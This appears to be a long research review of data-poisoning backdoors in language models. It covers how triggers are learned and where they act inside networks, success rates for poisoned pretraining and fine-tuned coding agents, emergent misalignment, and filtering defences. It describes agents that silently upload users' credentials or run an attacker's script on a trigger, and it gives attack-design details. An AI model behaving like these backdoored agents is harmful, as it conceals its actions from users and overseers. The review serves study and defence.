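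As the clean data grows, L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. A web-sized training set presumably contains enough contrasting text to keep L near this limit. If so, the formula would also explain why the number of poisoned documents in pretraining matters more than their share, but Clarke and colleagues did not test this.

The formula fails in several cases. Without clean data, it limits L to at most a/(a + c), about 0.03 here, regardless of the amount of poison. Yet Gemma began to learn the trigger from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone, and with 200,000 it answered Michael in German every time. In an experiment with a misaligned teacher, about 4,700 poisoned and 95,300 clean examples produced a misalignment rate of 70%, while 150,000 of each produced 26%, even though the formula gives a higher value for the second mixture.

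It also leaves out how training proceeds. Qwen needed roughly one poisoned list per batch to learn the trigger, and with only 500 poisoned lists, a large amount of clean data weakened the effect again. That minimum can't be general, since most batches in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues contained no poison. The difference may arise because a number list probably carries a much weaker signal than a page of gibberish. Gemma never answered in German when trained with plain gradient descent instead of the usual optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight.

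### Which part of the phrase becomes the trigger?

Clean data can teach a model to distinguish a trigger phrase from the task, but not which words in the phrase matter if they always occur together. Models resolve this ambiguity differently. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, fine-tuned small models to classify prompts as safe or as attempted prompt injections. The trigger, a citation of a section in an RFC (one of the numbered documents that define internet standards), made the classifier label an attack as safe.

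A version of Qwen with 1.5 billion weights let through every attack that came with the trigger after training on 25 poisoned examples and 546 clean ones. With 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs also worked 96% of the time, and leaving out the section number made little difference. Citations of other standards in the same format worked only 17% of the time, so the model had learned something close to "RFC followed by a number" rather than any citation of a technical standard. Other RFCs worked less well when there were fewer poisoned examples. With 20, they were only about half as effective as the exact trigger.

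A Llama model with 1 billion weights, trained on the same trigger, responded to a different part of it, the citation's first word, "per". It passed 90% of attacks that began with any phrase starting with that word in lower case. An attacker can't fully control what the model learns, and a defender who knew the phrase might still not know which word triggers the behaviour.

Lelle also tried a longer trigger made of common words. It worked 79% of the time with 25 poisoned examples, compared with 100% for the RFC citation. The model responded to a combination of the words rather than to any single one. This is consistent with rare tokens being easier to learn, although the two phrases also differed in length and meaning.

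Rare phrases do not always become effective triggers, though. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, tested nine trigger phrases that were all rare in pretraining text but common in post-training data. The target behaviour was to send the user's question to the attacker's server. Phrases that resembled instructions for a multiple-choice test worked well. The model contacted the server on 94 to 95% of prompts with the phrase and on 0 to 18% of those without. Fragments of medical records barely became triggers. The model contacted the server on 28 to 29% of prompts without them, almost as often as a model trained to do so on every prompt (32%).

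Parts and misspellings of a trigger often keep some of its effect. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) used the name "James Bond" as a trigger and found that variants such as "Jim Bond" could still activate the backdoor, though the full name in the right order was the most effective.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that a trigger's exact form hardly matters. They planted three backdoors in each of two models with about 7 billion weights, each with a trigger meant to make the model answer harmful questions. Then they tried ten alternatives to each trigger. For one trigger in Llama 2, the original made the model answer 70% of 50 questions, and the alternatives 32 to 66%. In Qwen 2.5, the original worked on 50% and the weakest alternative on 6%.

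Their conclusion is too strong. All of the alternatives were pieces of the original trigger, such as its last few letters, so the experiment doesn't show that unrelated words activate a backdoor. The differences between 6% and 50% are also hard to call unimportant. The experiment does show that a model can respond to many strings near the trigger. A near-trigger test that tries only one wrong word, like "tambourine" for "tangerine", could easily miss this. Before training, though, the attacker seems fairly free to choose the trigger word. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) reports similar attack success rates after replacing its trigger word with either of two others.

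### From the trigger to the behaviour inside the network

Clarke and colleagues examined the internals of two of their student models for signs of what each had learned. For each token it processes, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to those numbers. An instruction to answer in German shifts the numbers in a particular direction, and the researchers measured how far fine-tuning had shifted them in the same direction.

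In a student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, the shift towards German near the end of the network was 100 units for prompts with Michael and 51 for other names. Neither shift was large enough to make it write any German. In the student trained on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones, the shift was 600 units with Michael. With other names, its activations moved about as far overall as the first student's, but in a direction almost at right angles to German. Roughly as the regression model predicts, poison alone pushes the model slightly towards German on every prompt, and adding clean data concentrates the push on the trigger.

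In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the whole path from trigger to behaviour in Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. A sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German. To test whether the triggers use parts of the network that already control its language, the researchers examined attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. They ran the model on a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its output on the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign-language continuation became.

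Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for each trigger with the ten most important for ordinary French or German text. Depending on the model and language, three to six of the ten heads matched, far more than expected by chance. They conclude that a trigger works through existing language circuits rather than separate ones. That seems right for part of the path, but four to seven of the ten heads were not shared. Disabling the shared heads made German continuations much less likely but had no significant effect on French ones in the two larger models, perhaps because French is close to a default language for Gaperon.

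*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-weight model. In the early layers, many attention heads combine the pieces of the trigger and write the result at its last token. No single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the last layer turns it into a preference for French words.

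Through much of the middle layers, probes trained to tell French from English classified the triggered text as English. But disrupting the last token's activations at any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal was already there. A defender looking for early signs of French would have missed it. Kulumba and colleagues also found that five of the six possible orders of the three Latin words worked at least 96% of the time, while the sixth, a full reversal, worked 70% of the time. The early heads appear to detect each word separately and add the results together, so word order has little effect.

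### Detecting a trigger and controlling the behaviour

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to study whether a backdoor in Gaperon can be removed by switching off the part of the network that responds to the trigger. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction, or feature, corresponds to one recognisable thing.

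Some features were active on every prompt with the French trigger and on none of the comparison text, but not all of them were useful for controlling the model's output. In one autoencoder trained on the output of attention heads, turning off the selected features did not reduce the rate of French on triggered prompts, and activating them on ordinary prompts produced French only 1% of the time. But turning off features from the residual stream at the same layer cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and activating one of them made 89% of ordinary English prompts continue in French. These were among the best results from many training runs, so a typical autoencoder would do worse.

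Stopping the behaviour was generally easier than producing it. For the German trigger, switching off the right features reduced the rate of German output from 92% to zero, but in a search across layers, activating a feature never produced German more than 1% of the time. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training data, but that can't be the whole reason, since an autoencoder trained on text without the triggers yielded a feature that, when activated, produced German on 93% of ordinary prompts.

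The researchers also knew the triggers, and found the detectors by comparing triggered prompts with other text. A defender would not know the trigger, which makes scanning a model for internal signs of it much harder.

The Gaperon results all concern a harmless change of language, which the model could already make. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors take over existing circuits in the same way. The study by Li and colleagues offers some evidence that they do. The researchers compared a backdoored Llama 2 model's activations for harmless questions, harmful questions, and harmful questions with the trigger. In the first layer, the activations for harmful questions were similar with and without the trigger. By the middle layers, the activations for questions with the trigger had moved towards those for harmless questions, and near the last layer they were more similar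 to those than to the activations for harmful questions without the trigger.

Li and colleagues infer that the trigger makes the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless, because its activations are similar for triggered harmful requests and harmless ones. But the activations could also be similar because the model is about to answer in both cases, whereas it refuses harmful requests without the trigger. They could still contain the information that the triggered request is harmful. Research on ordinary models suggests that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

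Researchers tested whether the differences in activation matter by scaling down the weights of the neurons whose activity changed most when the trigger was present. Changing only 0.1% of neurons reduced the attack success rate by more than 95% relative to its original level across six open models, which kept 97% of their performance on normal tasks on average. A small group of neurons therefore seems to be necessary for the backdoor, but the test does not show whether they carry information about harm or only help determine whether the model answers.

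## How reliably does a planted keyword work?

Published success rates for planted triggers range from almost 100% to almost zero. The highest are for simple behaviours, such as gibberish or a change of language, and for behaviours that an attacker fine-tunes into a finished model. Rates are usually much lower when the attacker can only add text to the pretraining data and wants the finished agent to take a specific action, because the backdoor then has to survive the developer's clean post-training.

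The best evidence on this weaker position comes from Hu and colleagues, who ran the whole process from poisoned pretraining data to a finished command-line agent.

### From poisoned web text to a command-line agent

They trained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, using the design of the open Qwen3 models. Poisoned documents, placed at random positions, made up 0.1% of the tokens. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them on thousands of topics and in dozens of styles, so that they had little in common besides the link between the trigger and the command.

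All the post-training data was clean. Supervised fine-tuning used about 144,000 examples, a little under half of them about command-line work. Preference training used 9,369 pairs of answers to teach the model safe behaviour. Reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks that a program could check, a tiny number by commercial standards.

The researchers then wrote about 1,000 test requests for each trigger. For the ordinary-string trigger, a user asks for help setting up software and mentions a file path that contains the company's name. None of these paths had appeared in the poisoned documents. For the rare-string trigger, a user asks for help with an unrelated task, such as checking which files changed recently, and pastes in a log or a colleague's message that contains the string, as in a prompt injection. The model answered each request 32 times. An answer counted as a success if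 it contained the complete command for fetching and running the attacker's script.

| Model size (weights) | Trigger | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | Ordinary string | 0.7% (0.0 to 1.7) | 13.1% (0.5 to 30.6) |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary string | 10.9% (1.5 to 25.7) | 51.9% (24.4 to 83.5) |
| 4 billion | Ordinary string | 50.9% (37.2 to 61.8) | 92.7% (87.9 to 96.7) |
| 600 million | Rare string | 0.1% (0.0 to 0.2) | 2.1% (0.0 to 3.6) |
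| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 0.4% (0.0 to 1.1) | 4.0% (0.3 to 9.4) |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 1.8% (0.2 to 4.0) | 10.5% (3.8 to 20.0) |

Each figure is the average of three training runs with different random seeds, followed by the lowest and highest results. Results varied widely between runs. With the ordinary-string trigger, one 1.7-billion-weight model issued the command at least once on 24.4% of requests and another on 83.5%. A developer normally trains a model of this kind once, so an attacker gets only one result from this range.

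These tests are also simpler than an agent's real work. Each is a single request with a single reply, and the researchers searched the reply for the command instead of running it. Not running the commands probably matters little, since according to a judge model, 98.5% of those after the ordinary-string trigger and 93.7% of those after the rare string would work as written.

Post-training did more to reveal the backdoor than to remove it. Before post-training, the 4-billion-weight models averaged a Pass@32 of 30.2% with the ordinary-string trigger, and the three runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average to 92.0%, and it barely changed after that. Hu and colleagues say the average started low because the base model had not learned the format in which the agent receives requests and issues commands. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore miss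 a backdoor that becomes obvious in the finished agent.

For the rare string, the average was 0.4% before post-training, 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning, 13.8% after preference training and 10.5% after reinforcement learning. The drop after reinforcement learning is small compared with the differences between runs, but it occurred at all three model sizes, so reinforcement learning probably weakens this backdoor somewhat. Longer reinforcement learning might weaken it more.

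### What 32 attempts can hide

The two measures for the rare string, 1.8% and 10.5%, are hard to reconcile at first. If every request had a 1.8% chance of success on each attempt, the share of requests with at least one success in 32 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%.

The observed share is 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated on a few requests. Requests on which the trigger never worked add nothing to Pass@1, so the average success rate on the others is

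1.8% / 10.5% ≈ 17%,

or five to six of the 32 attempts. The trigger therefore works moderately well on about a tenth of the requests and was never seen to work on the rest. For the ordinary-string trigger, the same division gives 55% on the requests where it worked at all, which were nearly all of them.

Pass@32 repeats the same request, while a real agent gets different ones, so it can understate the chance that an attacker gets the one success they need. If a user sends 32 requests that contain the rare string and vary as much as those in the test, each has a 1.8% chance of success on average. The chance of at least one success is then 44%, about four times the reported Pass@32 of 10.5%. The 10.5% figure is a better estimate for a user who keeps sending nearly identical requests, and 1.8% is the estimate for a user who meets the trigger once.

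One success is enough for this attack. The script can do anything the agent is allowed to do, including installing software that keeps the attacker's access open, and a failed attempt doesn't produce a complete attack command for anyone to notice. An attacker who types the trigger to get a forbidden answer doesn't need it to work every time either, because trying again takes almost no effort.

Reliability per attempt matters more when the attacker gets only one chance, such as when a victim's agent will visit a web page only once. It also matters when the agent has to misbehave several times in a row. An attack that needed five steps, each with an independent 50.9% chance of success, would succeed about 3% of the time. If someone reviews the agent's commands, each success also gives the reviewer a chance to catch the attack, so a backdoor that works often is less attractive to an attacker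 than one that works at the right moment.

### Do ordinary strings make better triggers than rare ones?

In the largest model, the ordinary string worked as a trigger 28 times as often per attempt as the rare string. This is surprising because rare strings should be easier to learn as triggers.

The difference may be due more to the kind of request than to the type of trigger. The requests with the company's name were about setting up software, where downloading and running a script is normal. For the rare string, the researchers left out requests to download or install anything, because these might lead the model to produce the command even without the trigger. The model therefore had to abandon the user's task and do something unrelated. A fair comparison would test both triggers on both kinds of request.

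The position of the rare string made little difference. Pass@32 was 12.5% when the researchers inserted the string at a random point in the request and 10.5% when they put it in pasted material. The exact file path hardly mattered either. Pass@1 was 50.9% with new paths and 50.0% with paths from the poisoned documents, so the model had learned something more general than a list of paths.

Without the trigger, the finished agents almost never issued the command. None did so on 300 ordinary command-line requests. On the rare-string requests with the trigger removed or replaced by a harmless identifier, they issued it in at most 0.06% of answers. Models with no poison in their training data never issued it, though they could not have learned the attacker's address.

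There is good evidence that the backdoor stays inactive during ordinary work, but neither of the two controls repeats the set-up requests with a different company's name in the path, so it is less clear how much the ordinary-string trigger depends on the name itself. If a request to install software were sometimes enough to activate the backdoor, the attack would affect more people than intended and be easier to discover.

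Hu and colleagues still consider ordinary-string triggers more dangerous, because the victim supplies them.

### Documents that state a rule and documents that show it

All the results so far are for poisoned documents that state the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose such as technical notes. Hu and colleagues also tested the more traditional design, in which each document shows an example conversation where the trigger appears and the assistant replies with the command.

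Documents that stated the rule worked far better than example conversations. In the 4-billion-weight models with the ordinary-string trigger, Pass@32 was 92.7% for the documents and 3.2% for the conversations, while Pass@1 was 50.9% for the documents and 0.1% for the conversations. With the rare string, example conversations had almost no effect at any model size.

The researchers suggest that example conversations teach the model a pattern of response, which clean conversations in post-training can overwrite. Documents that state a rule would instead teach it something like a belief about which command a situation calls for, and nothing in post-training contradicts that belief. The idea comes from earlier work that changed models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents.

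A simpler possible explanation is that the models learned to issue the command only in the chat formats (the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's) used in the example conversations. The researchers used 32 public formats but left out the one the finished agent uses, because an attacker wouldn't know it. Fine-tuning studies give this explanation some support, because example conversations work extremely well there when their format matches the one used in the test. But those models also don't go through a long clean post-training afterwards, so both explanations remain possible.

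Zhang and colleagues found that compliance with harmful requests did not survive post-training, but they had used example conversations. Given the comparison above, documents that state a rule might have done better.

### Larger models and smaller doses

The success rate rose with model size for both triggers. Models of all three sizes trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, so the comparison is cleaner than in studies where larger models also get more data. With the ordinary-string trigger, the least successful 4-billion-weight run did better than the most successful 1.7-billion-weight run. The success rates of the two smaller sizes overlapped.

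Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training, and they expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. This is plausible, but their largest model has only 4 billion weights, and the evidence from fine-tuning about the effect of model size is mixed.

They also tried smaller doses, with only one run each. With the rare string and the 4-billion-weight model, Pass@32 after all training fell from 20.0% at the full dose to 0.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The difference between 0.8% and 1.4% is probably noise.

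A positive success rate can mean little, as the result for 2,500 documents shows. The 1.4% rate means that the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 14 of 1,000 requests. Pass@1 was 0.07%, or about 22 of 32,000 answers. This model never issued the command on the same requests without the trigger, so the backdoor does seem to exist. But some other poisoned models issued it without any trigger on up to 1.0% of requests in 32 attempts, which is not much less than 1.4%.

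Each document was about 200 tokens long, so 2,500 of them contain roughly 500,000 tokens. That is slightly more poison than Souly and colleagues used to make a 13-billion-weight base model produce gibberish. Similar amounts of poison can therefore make one behaviour dependable and leave another barely detectable. When Hu and colleagues used only 250 documents, the attack failed in all five runs, which covered both triggers and all three model sizes.

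One of the single runs fits none of these patterns. A 1.7-billion-weight model trained on 40 billion tokens, with 50,000 poisoned documents, reached a Pass@32 of 20.8% with the rare string. Models of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens averaged only 4.0%, although they had about ten times as many poisoned documents and four times the poisoned share. For a backdoor this weak, random variation between training runs seems to matter as much as the amount of poisoned data.

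### Agents that an attacker fine-tunes

Success rates are much higher when the attacker controls the fine-tuning and publishes the finished model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises BadAgent, an early study of such attacks from 2024. It used models with 6 to 13 billion weights, which carried out hidden actions such as downloading malware or buying a product of the attacker's choice. The trigger appeared either in the user's request or in the agent's surroundings, such as on a web page, and worked more than 85% of the time, but half of the fine-tuning examples in the main experiments were poisoned.

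In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used the date as a trigger. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights on conversations about software tasks. When the system message gave the year as 2026, the models did what the user asked and also uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker. This happened on at least 99.6% of 1,000 triggered requests and on at most 0.6% of requests with an earlier date. The models always chose the most probable next token in this test, so the figures describe single attempts.

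None of the replies mentioned the upload. The original model mentioned it more than 90% of the time when the researchers put the same upload into its conversation. The poisoned examples had taught the model to upload the data without mentioning it, because each example was an ordinary conversation with one extra command and an unchanged reply. A user who relies on the agent's own summary would see nothing wrong.

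Those figures are for backdoors that worked, and an attacker can't count on getting one. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 versions of the smaller model with different amounts of poisoned and clean data, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. With fewer than 750 poisoned examples, no model reached that rate. Success became common at about 1,000. Near the threshold, four runs on the same mixture with different seeds had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so an attacker would have to test the model to find out how well the backdoor worked.

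The amount of clean data determined how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Among models with an installed backdoor, 31 of the 36 trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. Only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones stayed within that limit, so a backdoor can have a high attack success rate and still be very conspicuous. The effect of clean data fits Clarke and colleagues' finding that such data can tie a behaviour to its trigger.

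Longer coding tasks seem to be harder to poison. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northeastern University and Microsoft, placed the trigger in material that a coding agent reads while it works, such as file search results. The study tested two open models, three programs for running coding agents, and three harmful actions. The highest success rate was 96.2%.

Fine-tuning on the poisoned examples made the models worse at programming, which could have discouraged people from using them. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks restored most or all of the lost ability without removing the backdoor, and some of the poisoned models scored higher than the originals on standard tests. The attacker can also choose whether the backdoor works in several agent programs or only in one.

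Syros and colleagues found that their attack almost never worked unless the poisoned examples included reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger. The models in *SilentCall* also reason before they answer, but did not need such reasoning in their poisoned examples. This may be because a date in the system message is easier to use than a string buried in the middle of a long task, though neither study tests this. If a backdoor does depend on the model acknowledging the trigger, anyone who reads its reasoning could notice the backdoor.

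Microsoft considers this a practical threat. In *Trained to betray*, a post on the company's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned that poisoned datasets and models that already contain a backdoor can cause malicious code to run. The two publications share three authors, so they are not independent.

These high rates are consistent with the much lower ones for pretraining. Unlike someone who edits web pages, the fine-tuning attacker chooses the final training steps, knows the format of the conversations, can test the result, and can discard a failed model.

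### Cues that merely resemble the training data

A model can also acquire a trigger that nobody chose. Earlier work found that training a model on a narrow harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can also make it harmful in unrelated ways, such as giving dangerous advice. This is called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing in harmless training data often left the misbehaviour in place, but only for prompts that resembled the harmful examples, so the problem can appear to be solved.

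In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions, but it gave some when the researchers connected the same questions to the sea. For instance, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to a question about making money quickly in the maritime industry, though neither prompt had anything to do with recipes.

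The effect was stronger with insecure code. The researchers mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data, then tested the models on general questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code. With 20% insecure code in the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when given the instruction, and the newer GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without the instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code.

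These rates are much lower than for most deliberately planted triggers in fine-tuned models, but the behaviour is broader. The models were trained on insecure code, with no examples of harmful advice after a formatting instruction. They generalised from that code both to new kinds of harm and to new prompts that somewhat resembled the training prompts.

Later training on clean data greatly reduced the effect. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions that included the formatting instruction. This was still about ten times the rate without the instruction, but a developer would need a very large test to notice misalignment at either rate.

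Inoculation prompting can also create a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 in which the assistant's answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The 90 examples shared an unusual formatting instruction. A model trained without an inoculation prompt answered "Hitler" 31% of the time when it was given that instruction and asked its name. The researchers then trained ten models with a prompt about adopting an unexpected character. In nine of them, the persona almost disappeared without the prompt but returned nearly 100% of the time with it.

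Prompts with a similar form also brought the persona back, including one that told the model never to adopt an unexpected character. With another similar prompt, the persona appeared 0% of the time in some models and up to 90% in others. The problem is not inevitable, since a different inoculation prompt had this side effect only when the test prompt closely resembled it. But accidental triggers are hard to predict, because their wording may mean the opposite of the training prompt.

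### Political words and insecure code

Something similar may have happened in a widely used model. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model with 671 billion weights. The security company gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied who the code was supposedly for, sometimes naming groups or places that are politically sensitive in China. These details were irrelevant to the tasks.

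When the prompt included no such details, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the starting rate. The absolute increase is about eight flawed programs per hundred. Nearly three quarters of the programs for Tibet still had no serious flaws, so the word "Tibet" is a very unreliable trigger compared with a planted backdoor.

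The Tibet figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each combination of details had 250 answers, five for each task, so the comparison is between 68 flawed programs and about 48. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. CrowdStrike tested 120 combinations against the baseline, so three or four would probably differ this much even if the words had no effect. CrowdStrike also found statistically significant increases across several related subjects (Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong), which is stronger evidence.

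Another language model judged whether the code was secure. It agreed with a human expert on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. That is enough agreement to compare averages, unless the political words also affected the judge.

Refusal was a more reliable effect. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, its reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but its final answer was a refusal. CrowdStrike tested the model without any external filter, so the refusals came from the model itself.

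No one has shown that data poisoning caused any of this. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code on purpose, and says it doesn't know the cause. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have given these names negative associations, which then affected unrelated work, as in emergent misalignment. Ordinary differences in the training data could also explain the results. An outside tester who sees only that a word makes a model's code worse can't tell whether someone planted that effect deliberately.

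## Can keyword filters stop poisoned data or triggered prompts?

An attacker usually has to get the trigger into the training data and later into a prompt, and a developer can use a keyword filter at either point. A training data filter discards documents that contain a listed string before the model learns from them. A prompt filter blocks or edits requests that contain one before the finished model answers them. Both work well if the developer knows which string to look for, but with a backdoor the developer usually doesn't.

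### Filtering a known topic

A keyword filter takes far less computing to run than even a small language model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a keyword filter to remove from a model's training data any biology that might help someone build a weapon. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject, and further checks produced a list of 6,178 terms. The filter flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms, which came to 8.42% of about 410 million pretraining documents.

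The list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant, compared with more than a third of the test set as a whole. The list includes ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics".

O'Brien and colleagues therefore also tried the list as a first pass. They kept every document with fewer than two terms and ran a small classifier only on the rest. In the last stage of pretraining, this cut the share of discarded documents from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering all the data this way would add less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

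The filter reduced the unwanted knowledge, as intended. On a multiple-choice test of that knowledge, where guessing would score 25%, a model with 6.9 billion weights scored 52.8% after training on unfiltered data and 39.9% after training on filtered data. Filtering did not noticeably weaken the model's general abilities.

Poisoned documents are harder to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues knew which topic they wanted to remove and had thousands of labelled examples of it, while a developer looking for poison usually doesn't know its topic and has no labelled examples. Missing a few documents also matters more. A model that trains on only 2% of the documents about a topic should learn much less about it, but a few hundred poisoned documents that get past a filter may be enough for the attack to work.

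A developer can sometimes find a trigger that isn't on a keyword list. One of the filters tested in *Phantom Transfer* compares how often each word occurs in a suspect dataset and in an ordinary one. It flagged every poisoned example and no clean ones in a standard backdoor dataset whose trigger was a made-up word. This works when the trigger is common in a fairly small fine-tuning set. In pretraining data, an odd string that occurs in 250 documents would hardly stand out, because the web is full of user names, product codes and misspellings that are about as rare.

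### How much planted text reaches the training data?

Developers already filter web text heavily for other reasons, and most planted text is lost on the way. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much would survive if an attacker added short passages to other people's web pages. They simulated the attack on stored copies of pages, so they planted nothing on the real web. For a page chosen at random from a large public crawl, the chance that the attacker's passage ends up in the training data is

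3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%,

or about 1 in 750. The first number is the share of pages that seemed to accept text from outsiders. Of the passages added to such pages, 71.9% were still there after software had converted the page to plain text. Of these, 5.5% passed the filters that the Allen Institute for AI used for Olmo 3's data, which remove spam-like pages, pages that are not in English and low-quality writing.

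None of those filters checks for poison. Text that real visitors wrote on the same kinds of pages survived them 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the planted text, so most of the losses seem to be due to the pages rather than the poison. Survival did not significantly improve when Graf and colleagues had a language model reword the planted passages over several rounds to get past the filters.

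Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Olmo 3's data. The comparison assumes that the attacker tries every page in the crawl. An attacker who wants only 250 passages in the final data would need roughly 190,000 attempts, which they consider feasible with automated tools.

But 250 of these passages would contain only about 3% as much poisoned text as the 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The passages averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens per document. Nobody has tested whether that would be enough for a backdoor. The 0.13% figure is also specific to one set of filters, and it may be too high, because some sites block automated posts in ways that a stored copy of the page doesn't reveal.

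### Rewriting removes gibberish but keeps claims

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested whether this also removes poison. They inserted four kinds of poisoned text into web documents and had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poisoned text | What the researchers looked for afterwards | Documents in which it survived |
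|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| A prompt repeated after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The content of the answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting preserves meaning and discards odd strings, so it is a fairly good defence against rare-string triggers even if the developer doesn't know them. It would probably work less well against an ordinary trigger such as a company's name, which a faithful paraphrase should keep. The most effective poison in the study by Hu and colleagues was ordinary prose that stated a rule, which looks more like the claims in the last row than like gibberish. Rewriting helps only if the developer doesn't also train on the original text.

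Graf and colleagues then tested whether planted claims affect a finished model. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company or product over a rival, such as one aircraft maker over another. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. An unpoisoned model did so a little more than half the time. Poisoning 0.1% of the training tokens raised the rate by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size.

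Clean fine-tuning removed most of this preference, and it removed more in the larger models. The smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, while the largest kept 2.6 of its 19.0. In Hu and colleagues' agents, however, success rates after post-training rose with model size. This may be because clean data counteracts a preference without a trigger more than a behaviour tied to one. But the two studies also used different kinds of poisoned text, so comparing them can't show whether this is the reason.

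The amount of poison made little difference after fine-tuning. The largest model kept 2.3 points with 1% of the poison and 2.6 with all of it, so a filter that removed 99% of this poison would have barely changed the finished model. Effects this small may be partly noise, though, because the researchers tested each model on only 20 held-out pairs of sentences for each of three rivalries.

### How accurate would a filter have to be?

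Suppose a developer has 260 million documents of about 1,000 tokens each, roughly the amount of text that Souly and colleagues used to train their 13-billion-parameter model. An attacker wants to make the model produce gibberish. In that study, this attack worked with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100, so the developer wants no more than 100 to remain after filtering. Suppose also that the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents.

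The filter then discards 260,000 clean documents, whatever the attacker does. The share of poisoned documents it has to catch (its recall) depends on how many there are. If the attacker has placed N documents in the data, the filter needs a recall of

1 − 100/N.

| Poisoned documents | Recall needed to leave 100 | Poisoned documents removed | Flagged documents that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
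| 250 | 60% | 150 | 1 in 1,734 |
| 2,500 | 96% | 2,400 | 1 in 109 |
| 25,000 | 99.6% | 24,900 | 1 in 11 |

Losing 260,000 clean documents is not much of a problem, because they are only a thousandth of the data, and O'Brien and colleagues discarded a share more than 80 times as large without noticeable harm. But a developer could not easily check the flagged documents by hand. If the data contained 250 poisoned documents, a person spending a minute on each flagged document would need about two years of full-time work to check them all, and would find 150 of the poisoned ones.

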